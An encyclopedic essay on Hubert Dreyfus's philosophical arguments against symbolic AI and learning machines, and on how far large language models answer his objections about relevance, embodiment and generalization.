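# Hubert Dreyfus and the skeptics of deep learning, language models and human-level AI

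## What Dreyfus argued against rule-based AI

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and one of the earliest and most persistent critics of artificial intelligence. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at the University of California, Berkeley, where he became known for his interpretations of the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He argued, against the AI researchers of his day, that human intelligence depends on having a body, on practiced skill and on a familiarity with the world that people rarely put into words, and that a program made of explicit rules could supply none of these.

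According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students at MIT told Dreyfus in the early 1960s that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked on computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, and through him RAND hired Hubert to assess its AI work. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In his report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared such forecasts with the record in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each area he found striking early results followed by unexpected difficulty. He judged machine translation the plainest failure, after five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in the decade following the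 first mechanical dictionary.

He expanded this review into a full philosophical argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A revised edition followed in 1979, and MIT Press reissued the book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In a long new introduction to that edition, Dreyfus treated rule-based AI as a thing of the past.

The strength of Dreyfus's claims changed between 1972 and 1992. In 1972 he held that rule-based AI would fail in practice and that machines lacked something people have. He also came close to saying that human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, was impossible, and wrote of reasons in principle why AI could never be completely realized. But he was speaking of digital computers. In the same book he assumed that someone could, in principle, build an artificial agent with a body from components sufficiently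 like those of a human being. By 1992 he conceded that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible, though he thought it had reached a dead end and saw no reason to expect it to recover.

### Symbolic AI and its four assumptions

Dreyfus argued against symbolic AI, which the philosopher John Haugeland later named "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for facts. Given symbols for "Rex is a dog" and "every dog is an animal", it can produce "Rex is an animal". Brey explains that the program responds only to the form of the symbols, and nothing in the process depends on what a dog is. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell believed that human thinking works the same way. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, guessed that a machine would need a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations and a million for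 very great intelligence. He invited doubters to multiply these numbers by ten.

Beneath this research Dreyfus found four assumptions that its practitioners took for granted:

- Biological: the brain processes information in discrete steps, using some equivalent of on/off switches.
- Psychological: the mind operates on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- Epistemological: whatever people can understand, someone could in principle express in formal rules.
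- Ontological: the world consists of facts that are independent of one another and of any situation.

The biological assumption is a matter for neuroscience, and Dreyfus thought the evidence was already against it. The psychological assumption matters to researchers who want to explain human thought. An engineer needs neither, since a machine might use rules to get the same results that people get in some other way. But the engineer still needs the epistemological assumption, which is justified only if the world consists of the separate, fixed pieces that the ontological assumption describes. Dreyfus called the ontological assumption the deepest of the four.

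### Why rules need a background

Dreyfus's argument against these assumptions begins with a point he took from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Someone has to judge whether a rule applies to the present case. If a second rule guides that judgment, someone has to judge whether the second rule applies too, and so on without end. Since people do manage to act, the chain must stop somewhere. Defenders of symbolic AI agreed, and held that it stops at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card or the points of a camera image. Dreyfus answered that such data mean nothing in human affairs until something relates them to a situation, and any rule for doing that would raise the same problem.

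Suppose programmers want a machine to make sense of a knife, one of Dreyfus's examples. They might start with the rule that knives are for eating. That rule fails in an operating room or a fight, so they limit it to homes. The machine then has to recognize a home. The programmers can list signs such as plates, chairs and people in everyday clothes, but each sign is ambiguous. A plate, for example, may be there to eat from, to sell or to throw. The room also has countless other features, such as its temperature or the number of people in it, and any of them might indicate some setting. Choosing among them requires a wider context. Dreyfus observed that we notice what people are wearing and ignore how many insects are in the room only because we are dealing with social life. So the programmers need rules for recognizing social life, and then rules for the wider range of human activity it belongs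 to. The widest context is the human world itself, which people don't recognize by checking a list of features, and no wider context remains to determine which features are relevant.

People escape the regress because they never start outside a situation. They walk into the kitchen with expectations carried over from a moment before, which rest on a lifetime of meals. This unstated practical and cultural understanding, which lets people see what matters in a situation, is usually called the background. Heidegger had described it through ordinary equipment. A driver sees another car's turn signal as a sign that the car is about to turn, without first seeing a blinking light and working out its significance. The signal has that meaning only among roads, vehicles and traffic rules. In 1992 Dreyfus added the example of entering a familiar kind of room. People ignore the dust unless they are janitors,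 and the windows unless the room is hot, without reviewing any facts about rooms.

The AI researcher Douglas Lenat was trying to write down the common-sense background in Cyc, a vast database of facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as the fact that when the president is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Dreyfus objected that much of this background is know-how, which people can have without knowing facts that would spell it out. He also observed that finding the relevant fact takes longer as such a database grows, whereas people find what is relevant more easily as they learn more about a situation. This is a strong objection to storing knowledge as separate statements, but a weaker one to machine intelligence in general.

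The regress does not by itself show that symbolic AI must fail. If some things had the same significance in every situation, as a red spot always sets off feeding in a young herring gull, programmers could anchor their rules to those things. Dreyfus granted this but denied that adult human life contains any such things. His argument is therefore conditional, as he said himself, and depends partly on an empirical claim.

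In practice, the same difficulty becomes the relevance problem, which is how to find the facts that bear on the present situation without checking countless others. Dreyfus illustrated it with betting on horses. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough, but a race can depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a death in the jockey's family. A program can never finish examining every such possibility, but if it excludes them in advance, it will sometimes miss what a person would catch. In a version Dreyfus took from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a bettor reads in the obituary column that the jockey's mother has died and immediately changes the bet. The bettor notices because he wants to win and knows what it is to strive for something and fall short.

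### Why the body matters

Only a creature with needs can want to win. Dreyfus developed this idea into a separate argument about embodiment, which means having a body whose abilities, needs and vulnerabilities shape how things appear and what they mean.

The argument is easiest to approach through a puzzle about similarity. Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, had shown that every pair of objects shares the same number of properties if all properties count equally. Among *n* objects, each way of separating those that have a property from those that lack it counts as one property, so there are 2ⁿ properties. Both members of any given pair have exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Two swans therefore share no more properties than a swan and a teapot. Anyone who finds the swans more alike is treating some properties as more important than others, and that ranking cannot be derived from logic.

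Dreyfus held that people understand things through their bodies and needs. Recognizing a chair means understanding its place in the lives of beings who have a certain shape and get tired. He took from Merleau-Ponty the view that perception is a bodily skill. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move the hand in a certain way and be ready for certain sensations. Before learning this skill, the person has only a confused impression. Someone who has learned to recognize roughness can detect it with a hand, a foot or even a glance, without matching lists of features.

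Dreyfus argued that human needs do not come as a list, unlike the ranked goals a programmer might give a machine. People often discover what they needed only when they get it. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and much else in his life takes on a different significance because of her.

Dreyfus believed that even reading draws on the body. Lenat had offered a test: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence is instead "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it," they know that "it" is the window. Lenat proposed to describe emotion and movement in enough detail for a program to reason about them. Dreyfus thought that readers work out what "it" means by imagining what they would feel and how they would get closer to something behind glass.

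The neurologist Oliver Sacks described a case that challenges Dreyfus's claim that common sense depends on having a body. Madeleine, who was blind from birth and unable to use her hands to read braille, had acquired common sense from books that other people read to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, social skills and a body with an inside and an outside, which could move through the world with help. This answer preserves his claim, but if so little bodily activity is enough, then common sense does not require the exploring hands and eyes that the 1972 book emphasizes, and it becomes harder to say which part of having a body is necessary.

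### From rules to expertise

By 1979 Dreyfus had concluded that the background consists largely of skills, but he still lacked an argument against those who believed that a skill is itself a set of stored rules. Stuart provided one with a model of how adults learn. Dreyfus and Dreyfus set out the model in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), which the US Air Force funded, and developed it in their book *Mind Over Machine* (1986).

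In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) describes the novice as following rules. The instructor breaks the task into features that a beginner can recognize in any context, which in chess include the balance of pieces and control of the center. An advanced beginner starts to see things that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks at the board with that goal in mind. A proficient player sees at once where the position is heading and what stands out in it, but may still have to work out the move. An expert also sees the move immediately.

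Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of rule-based programs, maintained that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus compared this to saying that everyone who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels now rides with invisible ones. The comparison weakens one reason for believing in hidden rules but does not prove that there are none. Critics said that Dreyfus and his brother had described how expertise feels but had not explained what produces it, and Newell and Simon argued that nobody had a specific alternative to symbols and rules. The brothers suggested that the brain might match situations the way holograms do, but Dreyfus later called this idea vague and implausible.

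### Papert's rebuttal

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, had already made the complaint about how thinking feels in a furious reply to Dreyfus's early papers, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He argued that our impression of our own minds does not determine how a machine must work to get the same result. It does not even reveal much about the brain, since a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate cells in the retina. Papert also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could succeed. For instance, Dreyfus had written as though a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. Papert said Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million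 times the capacity might do, and had mistaken the field's move into specialized problems for stagnation. He noted with relish that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus. Papert agreed that Merleau-Ponty had seen the inadequacy of crude models of human behavior, but denied that programs had to conform to those models.

Some of this criticism was valid. In 1965 Dreyfus had relied on Descartes's argument that no machine could have enough different states to meet every situation. By 1972 he granted that modern computers have so many possible states that the argument proves little. His argument about the regress of contexts is stronger, because it doesn't depend on introspection or the pace of research. Papert's question about size had no answer at the time, and neither man could test it.

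Dreyfus's 1972 argument left a gap because it was directed at programs written to have adult intelligence from the start. He allowed that a machine that began with a few fixed responses, as babies do, and learned the rest might avoid the regress. But he could not see how fixed responses would ever grow into a flexible sense of the situation, and he knew of no AI project that was trying this approach. Twenty years later, researchers were training networks without writing rules for the task, which raised the question of whether a machine that learns without explicit rules avoids the fault he found in symbolic AI. He devoted the last part of his new introduction to these networks.

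## What Dreyfus said about neural networks and reinforcement learning

A neural network's behavior comes from the strengths of its many connections, which training adjusts. Dreyfus wrote about these networks at length, usually with his brother Stuart, who contributed to the last part of the 1992 introduction. They welcomed networks as evidence against the philosophy behind symbolic AI, but doubted that networks would ever show human common sense.

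Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus took up neural networks in 1988. Thirty years earlier, Frank Rosenblatt had built simple networks, called perceptrons, that learned to sort patterns. Minsky and Papert attacked this work in a 1969 book. Their mathematics covered only networks with a single layer, but most researchers considered the matter settled, and Rosenblatt lost his funding. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, argued that networks had lost out before anyone had tested them fairly, partly because of a philosophical prejudice in favor of breaking everything into separate elements. They added that the revived approach might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail", and by 1992 they thought it likely that it would fail.

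### Acting without a theory

The brothers welcomed neural networks as possible evidence against a belief they traced from Plato through Descartes to symbolic AI. The belief was that anyone who acts intelligently in some domain must have a theory of it, meaning a set of features that are the same in every context and principles that connect them to the right responses. A network receives only examples. Its input units register an example, hidden units combine their signals, and output units give the answer. After each error, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the connections between units to bring the answer closer to the correct one. If such a network can cope with a domain, perhaps people can also cope without a theory.

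A defender of the old belief could reply that the hidden units had come to encode the theory during training. The brothers saw that inspecting one network cannot settle this. Every hidden unit responds to some set of input patterns, so an observer can always invent a name for that set and call the unit a detector of that feature. They proposed instead to train several networks from different random starting connection strengths and see whether the same features appear in all of them.

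Their main evidence was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, 1987) showed it seven letters at a time and trained it to give the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 80 hidden units and 18,629 adjustable connection strengths. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. It got 78% of the sounds right on the next 439 words, which it had not been trained on.

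In the 1992 introduction, the brothers reported that analysis of NETtalk's hidden units had revealed no consistent higher-order features across different starting strengths. This leaves out part of the result. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could not match individual hidden units in one network with units in another, but they also calculated the average activity of all 80 units for each of 79 letter-sound pairings and grouped the pairings by similarity. Three networks with different random starts produced the same hierarchy of groups, apart from some details, with vowels completely separated from consonants.

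The brothers acknowledged this consistent structure in an endnote but discounted it because it depended on the correct pronunciation as well as on the letters. That is a weak reply, since any theory of English pronunciation has to be about how letters go with sounds. NETtalk supports the narrower conclusion that a network can learn a skill without being given a theory, and that networks that perform equally well can differ completely unit by unit.

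They were more willing to give up another argument. In 1988 they had argued that the features a network's hidden units responded to could not belong to the domain itself, because further training would change them. By 1992 they saw that this begged the question, because a network that had found the right theory would make no more mistakes and would need no further training.

### The generalization argument

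The brothers expected networks to meet the old problem of common sense in a new form. They set out the argument in 1988 and repeated much of it word for word in 1992:

1. An intelligent network must generalize, which means giving the same response to new cases of the same type.
2. Any set of examples fits many definitions of "the same type".
3. People share a sense of which definition is reasonable.
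4. Designers must build that sense into a network by ruling out the generalizations they do not want.
5. What is reasonable depends on the context, so a sense built in for one context will not carry over to others.

The same examples can fit more than one rule, as intelligence tests show. Most people continue the series 1, 2, 4 with 8, but 7 fits equally well if the rule is to add one, then two, then three. When a network gives an unexpected answer, its designer may say that it failed to generalize, but one could equally say that it was following a different rule.

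The brothers traced the shared human sense of similarity partly to the body, which they wrote normally leads us to see symmetric objects as similar. If a machine treated mirror images as different but grouped together all objects with any red on them, we would call it stupid, although its categories are as logical as ours. People therefore want a machine to generalize appropriately, extending what it has learned in ways they would find reasonable.

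Designers of the time tried to make networks generalize appropriately by building them to produce only generalizations chosen in advance. Given enough examples, only one of these would fit. The Dreyfus brothers accepted this method for toy problems. They argued that it would not be enough beyond them, because much of intelligence is generalizing in a way that suits the situation, and the network would have only the intelligence its designer had built in for one situation. They concluded that a network might have to share the size, architecture and initial connections of the human brain. To learn from its own experience, it would also require human needs, desires and emotions, and a humanlike body that can be injured.

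The last premise is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that designers must choose the restrictions for each context separately. Loose restrictions that suit many contexts might work if the examples were varied enough, as the makers of language models later tried to show. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, argued that even tens of thousands of correct cases do not determine how a network will respond to a new one. Two networks could give the same answers to every training case and completely different answers to new cases, because of their starting connection strengths or details of the training. The brothers added that the few successes reported at the time came from researchers who had trained many networks and publicized the best.

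Human experts usually agree with one another even though each has learned from different cases. The Dreyfus brothers explained this with their model of skill, in which learners begin with rules and later leave them behind. Experts who start from the same rules acquire similar brain connections, and later experience seldom makes those connections very different. The brothers suggested training networks in the same order, rules first, though nobody knew how to give a network a beginner's concepts. They were not hopeful about general intelligence in the following century. But they saw no obvious theoretical reason why networks could not master chess, where biological needs and social behavior hardly matter.

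### The tank story

Both 1992 texts illustrate the generalization argument with the same story. The US Army trained a network to tell photographs of a forest with partly hidden tanks from photographs of the forest alone. The network also did well on photographs that the researchers had held back from training, but it failed completely on new pictures they took in the same forest. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks dated from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

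The brothers called this story a legend in the article but presented it as fact in the book, as Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks*. It probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern Branwen collected versions that differ on the decade, the weather and even the task, which in some tellings was to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones. Branwen traced the probable origin to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a 1960s conference about an early project on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs.

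Networks do sometimes learn accidental features of their training data, so the danger in the story is real. Dreyfus drew a broader conclusion, that a network must share our common-sense understanding of the world to generalize in ways we consider appropriate. The story does not establish this, because photographs of tanks in both kinds of weather would have removed the misleading clue without giving the network any common sense. However, someone would have had to think of taking those photographs, which leads to the brothers' next objection.

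### Who supplies the intelligence?

NETtalk and the network in the tank story learned under supervision, meaning a person gave them examples with the correct answers. The brothers argued that the person who chooses good examples supplies the intelligence, and the network merely stores it in its connection strengths. The network cannot recognize a situation in which its training no longer applies. After the oil crisis of 1973, for example, even an expert might not have known the right responses to teach it. They called the learning ability of such networks "almost illusory". That goes too far, because NETtalk correctly pronounced most of the sounds in words it hadn't been trained on, but they were right about changed conditions.

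They saw a partial remedy in reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a signal that scores the results of actions. Their example is a device that must find the shortest way from A to B in a city. At each intersection it chooses a direction and observes the distance to the next intersection. For each intersection it learns only the best direction and a "value", its current estimate of the shortest distance from there to B. It doesn't draw a map or remember whole routes.

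Suppose the device is at an intersection with an estimated 10 blocks to go. It turns left, travels 2 blocks and reaches an intersection with an estimated 7 blocks to go. The route now appears to be 9 blocks long, so the device becomes more likely to turn left at the first intersection in future, and it lowers its estimate for that intersection from 10 toward 9. In symbols, if *V(s)* is the estimate at intersection *s*, and *d* is the distance from there to the next intersection *s′*, the device moves *V(s)* toward *d + V(s′)*. Over many trips, accurate estimates spread backward from B through the city.

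Nobody has to tell the device the correct turn, and if the roads change, it will adjust its choices to the distances it observes. The brothers thought this fitted human skill well, because people learn most skills by trial and error, and experts can often judge at once how good a situation is without being able to explain why. Reinforcement learning therefore resembled what Dreyfus called skillful coping, acting well without consulting rules or an inner model of the world.

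Reinforcement learning had also produced an impressive backgammon player. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), Tesauro described a network that started with no built-in knowledge of the game and learned by playing against itself. It reached a "fairly strong intermediate level" and surpassed comparable networks trained on a massive set of data from human experts. The Dreyfus brothers rated it higher, as the equal of a good human tournament player. But they noted that the method did not guarantee that the network would generalize correctly to new positions, and suspected that backgammon might not require much accuracy. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1992), Tesauro also reported that the hidden units had apparently discovered useful features of the game. The brothers did not discuss this result, which bears on their claim that networks do without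 a theory.

### The circularity of relevance

A learner outside a board game meets far more situations than it can practice, so it has to treat some of them as alike. It could do this by considering only the relevant features. But to know which features are relevant, it must know what kind of situation it is in, and to know that, it must recall the relevant past situations. This is the relevance problem applied to machines that learn, and the Dreyfus brothers called it the circularity of relevance.

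The Dreyfus brothers imagined a baseball manager whose computer holds facts about every player. Late in a game the manager replaces batter A with batter B, who hits a home run and wins the game. The team's owner complains that B has the lower batting average. The manager replies that B has the higher average in day games, and this was a day game. The owner answers that B does worse against left-handed pitchers, and the pitcher was left-handed. More facts would only prolong the argument. In their view, experience lets the manager see the situation in a way that makes certain facts relevant.

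David Chapman and Leslie Kaelbling had proposed that a machine could learn relevance from statistics. Their procedure begins by treating every feature as irrelevant. It then records how results vary with each feature and marks a feature as relevant if it seems to make a difference. The brothers raised three objections:

- A feature may matter only in combination with others, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Thirty yes-or-no features already have more than a billion possible combinations of values.
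- A feature may matter in some situations and not in others, so the machine would need separate statistics for each situation.
- No limit exists on the features that might conceivably matter, and nobody knew how a machine could add new ones when its original list proved inadequate.

But they also wrote that the brain probably does "something vaguely of this sort". They noted that it has hundreds of trillions of adjustable connections and can gather statistics on a scale far beyond any computer they could foresee. The objections about combinations and separate situations therefore concern quantity. They show that the procedure was impractical on the machines of 1992, but not that it would be impractical on a much larger machine.

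### The reward rule and the dilemma of 1992

One problem would remain even if engineers solved all of these. In reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write the rule that scores each result. For a route or a game, the rule follows from the task, since a shorter path or a win is better, but ordinary life has no such score. Even on the simplistic assumption that people try to maximize their satisfaction, the programmer would need a rule giving the satisfaction that each possible action brings in each possible situation. People don't have or need such a rule, because they can sense directly from their needs, desires and emotions whether what they are doing is appropriate. Those needs, desires and emotions may in turn depend on having a vulnerable body and a culture.

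The difficulty is real, but this objection does not show that it is insoluble. People can often tell good behavior from bad without being able to state a rule, so a machine might learn the score from their judgments. The brothers did not discuss that possibility. They could still have replied that the intelligence came from the people making the judgments, as they had said it came from the trainer in supervised learning.

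Dreyfus closed the 1992 introduction with what he called a deep dilemma for all work in AI. Builders of symbolic AI must write down everything that people understand simply by being human. Builders of learning machines avoid this work, but their machines need enough human concerns and human structure to generalize as people do. Dreyfus judged that building such a machine was at least as unlikely as capturing our humanity in symbols.

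Some of the premises behind this judgment are practical. The brothers thought computer memories were too small and the necessary statistics too numerous. They also stressed how little anyone knew about the brain, in particular about how moods and expectations shape what a person notices and how the brain directs the senses toward what matters. Larger machines, more data or better neuroscience could overcome these obstacles. The brothers accepted that people could in principle understand the brain's mechanisms and duplicate them in hardware to produce intelligence in restricted domains. They called reinforcement learning "a small step in the right direction". They expected no substantial progress in the foreseeable future, but did not claim it was impossible.

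The premises about needs, emotions, the body and culture are more fundamental, because faster computers do not supply any of these. If things are relevant only to a being that cares how they turn out, then a machine that cares about nothing lacks something people have. To conclude that the machine will fail in practice, Dreyfus also needed the premise that only a being with human concerns can learn to generalize as people do. He made this premise plausible with examples such as mirror images but did not prove it, and a successful learning machine would challenge it more than any other part of his argument.

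### Heideggerian AI and the rabbit's brain

Dreyfus returned to these questions when several researchers were trying to build machines based on ideas he had drawn from Heidegger. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) asked whether they had solved the relevance problem. He concentrated on a version called the frame problem, which is how a machine can determine which of its stored facts to revise when something in the world changes.

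Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had built mobile robots that consulted their sensors instead of keeping an inner model of the world, so they had no stored description to go out of date. Dreyfus considered this an important advance. But the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn, which made them more like ants than people. Brooks had avoided the frame problem without solving it. He and the philosopher Daniel Dennett then set out to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which by Dreyfus's account achieved none of its goals. Dreyfus recalled his brother Stuart's joke that expecting such a leap was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward flight to the moon.

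Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, wrote Pengi, a program that played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi represented things by their role for the player at that moment. Chapman's everyday example of such a role was "the-cup-I-am-drinking-from", which can be a different cup each time. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger's account of equipment better than he had. Still, the programmers had decided beforehand what could be relevant, rules determined Pengi's responses, and it learned nothing from playing.

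Dreyfus found a more promising approach in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who had studied how rabbits learn smells. A hungry rabbit sniffs about until it finds food, and the success strengthens connections in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. When the rabbit later meets a similar smell, activity throughout the bulb settles into a characteristic pattern, which Freeman called an attractor, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. He found that the pattern depends more on what the smell means to the animal, given its past experience, than on the chemical stimulus. Learning a new smell also shifts the patterns for all the others.

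For Dreyfus this suggested how a brain could respond to relevance directly. The rabbit's whole history with carrots has shaped the state its brain settles into, and that state already prepares it to eat, so it doesn't need to identify a carrot, look up facts about carrots and work out which apply. If things go badly, the brain jumps to another attractor. Dreyfus thought Freeman's model needed reinforcement learning to explain how this happens. On this account, when the carrot proves hard to reach, the expected reward drops, and the rabbit may start dragging the carrot instead of eating it.

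Freeman had programmed his model on a digital computer, so Dreyfus was not objecting here to computers as such. He wrote that time would tell whether the model was on the right track. The evidence came largely from rabbits, and recognizing a carrot is far simpler than seeing that a death in a jockey's family should change a bet. Dreyfus nevertheless argued that even the bettor's ability no longer seems a mystery once we see ourselves as skilled beings whose brains are tuned by experience in this way.

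Dreyfus thought that a model of the body was still missing. A smell is significant to a rabbit because of the rabbit's needs and the way it moves. For things to matter to a machine as they matter to people, he argued, its programmers would have to add a model of a body very much like ours, with our desires, pleasures, pains, ways of moving and cultural background. He wrote that supercomputers containing such detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world". This was more categorical than anything he had said about learning machines in 1992, but his only new argument for it was how much the model would have to include. He had also set aside the kind of meaning that he believed only people have, which comes from the stand they take on who they are.

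## Which of his objections language models have met

Dreyfus died in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions. An LLM has no body, needs or upbringing, and nobody wrote down for it what people understand by being human. If Dreyfus's 1992 argument was right, such a machine should generalize in ways that people find bizarre. Instead, LLMs translate, hold conversations, write programs and prove new theorems, which suggests that he was wrong about what learning requires.

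Martin and Williams (2025) argue in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* that Dreyfus overlooked a way for machines to use human skill. They find this oversight in what he wrote about chess.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

Dreyfus never declared that computers would never play good chess, though in a popular story he did and then lost to one. Dennett told it this way on the BBC in 2017. Dreyfus did lose to a computer in 1967, when he played MacHack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had developed at MIT. A 1997 magazine article also wrongly attributed to him the claim that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams trace this error to a single sentence in his 1965 report, where Dreyfus recorded that a program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, in 35 moves.

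Dreyfus's own recollection was also too favorable. The day after IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess, because it is a formal game. His 1965 report does imply this, since he granted there that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit. But he also listed chess among "uncomputable games", arguing that no machine could in practice work through all the possibilities. He was therefore pessimistic about computer chess in practice, and he turned out to be wrong.

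### The possibility he missed

Martin and Williams reconstruct this pessimism as an argument by elimination. One option is for a computer to follow every possible line of play to its end. Claude Shannon, a pioneer of computer chess, estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible games. Searching them all would take a one-megahertz computer 10⁹⁰ years.

Or it might use a mathematical shortcut, as a computer called Nimrod did in 1951 for the game of nim. Two players take turns removing any number of matches from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. A player can play perfectly by writing the number of matches in each row in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every binary place. Rows of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so the middle place has a single 1. Taking two matches from the row of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, which have an even number of 1s in every place. Dreyfus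 assumed that chess has no such shortcut, but gave no general argument for this.

The remaining option was to look ahead selectively, using rules of thumb to discard pointless moves. Shannon had noted that such rules hold only "other things being equal". Dreyfus believed experts know when to break the rules but could never put that knowledge into further rules.

Deep Blue did search selectively, but its memory also held 700,000 games played by grandmasters. When a position had occurred in one of these games, the program checked which moves the players had chosen, how often, how highly ranked they were and how the games had ended. It gave a bonus to moves with a good record, and sometimes played such a move without any search. According to Martin and Williams, Dreyfus's argument omits the possibility that a machine can draw on records of skilled behavior, as Deep Blue did, without anyone stating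 the skill as rules. Dreyfus could then be right that expertise does not consist of rules and still be wrong about what a rule-following machine can do with records of it.

They add that one could almost call the stored games an early large language model, written in chess notation. The comparison works for the source of the skill, because an LLM's training text is also a by-product of people using their skills, in this case explaining, arguing and translating. It works less well for the method, because Deep Blue looked for an identical position in the records and had to search when it found none. An LLM constantly receives sentences that nobody has written before, so it has to generalize, and the Dreyfus brothers expected networks to fail at this.

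By 1992 the brothers had also considered machines that learn from human examples, so the omission is only in the earlier argument. They argued that the intelligence comes from whoever supplies the examples. Martin and Williams largely agree. They describe ChatGPT as the machine part of an "extended-mind cyborg" whose human partners write the training text and the prompts. But they regard this dependence on people as a new kind of collaboration, while the brothers considered it a defect.

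AI systems do not always need human records. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go, which Dreyfus had classed with chess as uncomputable, by playing against itself. In a set of course slides titled *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks now outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had found stagnation in 1965, the exception being problem solving. Martin and Williams remarked that deductive logic did not seem to be ChatGPT's greatest strength. Both judgments are out of date, since LLMs have now proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

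### How a language model weighs context

Dreyfus had called translation AI's clearest failure. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, call the task of matching a human reader's grasp of context "Dreyfus' Challenge". Their example is "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." The first sentence alone could be about a bird. SYSTRAN, a rule-based translator dating from the 1960s, might well translate "duck" as the bird, because its rules cannot use the sentence that follows.

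An LLM handles context through a step called attention. For each word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, known as a query, a key and a value. It scores another word by multiplying the numbers in the current word's query by the matching numbers in that word's key and adding the products. If the scores are *s₁, s₂, …*, word *i* receives the weight *e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)*, so the weights add up to 1. The network then averages the words' values using these weights and uses the result to update its representation of the current word.

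A language model can use the surrounding words to interpret "duck" in "As the football flew over the pond, he saw her duck" and "While the football lay by the pond, he fed her duck." In a simplified example where only "football" and "pond" influence "duck", they might score 2 and 0 in the first sentence. Since *e²* is about 7.39 and *e⁰* is 1, "football" gets a weight of 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and "pond" gets about 0.12, which makes the verb more likely. In the second sentence the scores might be 0 and 2, which reverses the weights and makes the bird more likely. The connection strengths are the same in both cases, but the scores differ because earlier steps have already mixed information from "flew" or "fed" into the other words. A real model includes many more words and repeats the calculation many times in each of its layers.

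Attention bears on all three of the brothers' 1992 objections to learning relevance from statistics, though not equally:

- It meets the objection that a feature may matter in some situations and not in others. The network needs no separate statistics for each situation, because it calculates the weights afresh from the context.
- It largely meets the objection that combinations of features are too numerous to count. The network never tabulates them. It applies the same connection strengths to combinations it has not met before, although nothing guarantees a sensible response to every one.
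- It only partly meets the objection that no list of features can be complete. Training forms the features, so nobody has to list them, and a prompt can introduce new facts. But a consideration that appears in neither the training nor the prompt has no way to enter the calculation.

The circularity of relevance also becomes less serious. A network with many layers can begin with a rough version of both the situation and its relevant features, and use each to refine the other. It also avoids the slowdown Dreyfus expected as Lenat's database grew, because a network of a given size does the same amount of calculation for a prompt of a given length, however much it has learned.

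*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a critique in Dreyfus's tradition, accepts that transformers, the networks built around attention, appear to have solved the mechanical problem he identified, but objects that calculating relevance is not the same as caring about anything.

### Common sense and appropriate generalization

Attention can use common sense only if the model has learned some in training. In *Should We Fear Large Language Models?*, Zhang (2024) used Heidegger to explain how text might supply it. People understand things through their place in human activities, so a tree is lumber to a builder and shade to someone walking in a park. Since people write about what they do, relationships between words record many of these connections. Even the know-how that Dreyfus found missing from Lenat's database affects what people write, much as a grandmaster's judgment affects the moves recorded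 in a game. Zhang also concluded that LLMs had no creative reasoning, but that conclusion is out of date because LLMs have since produced new proofs.

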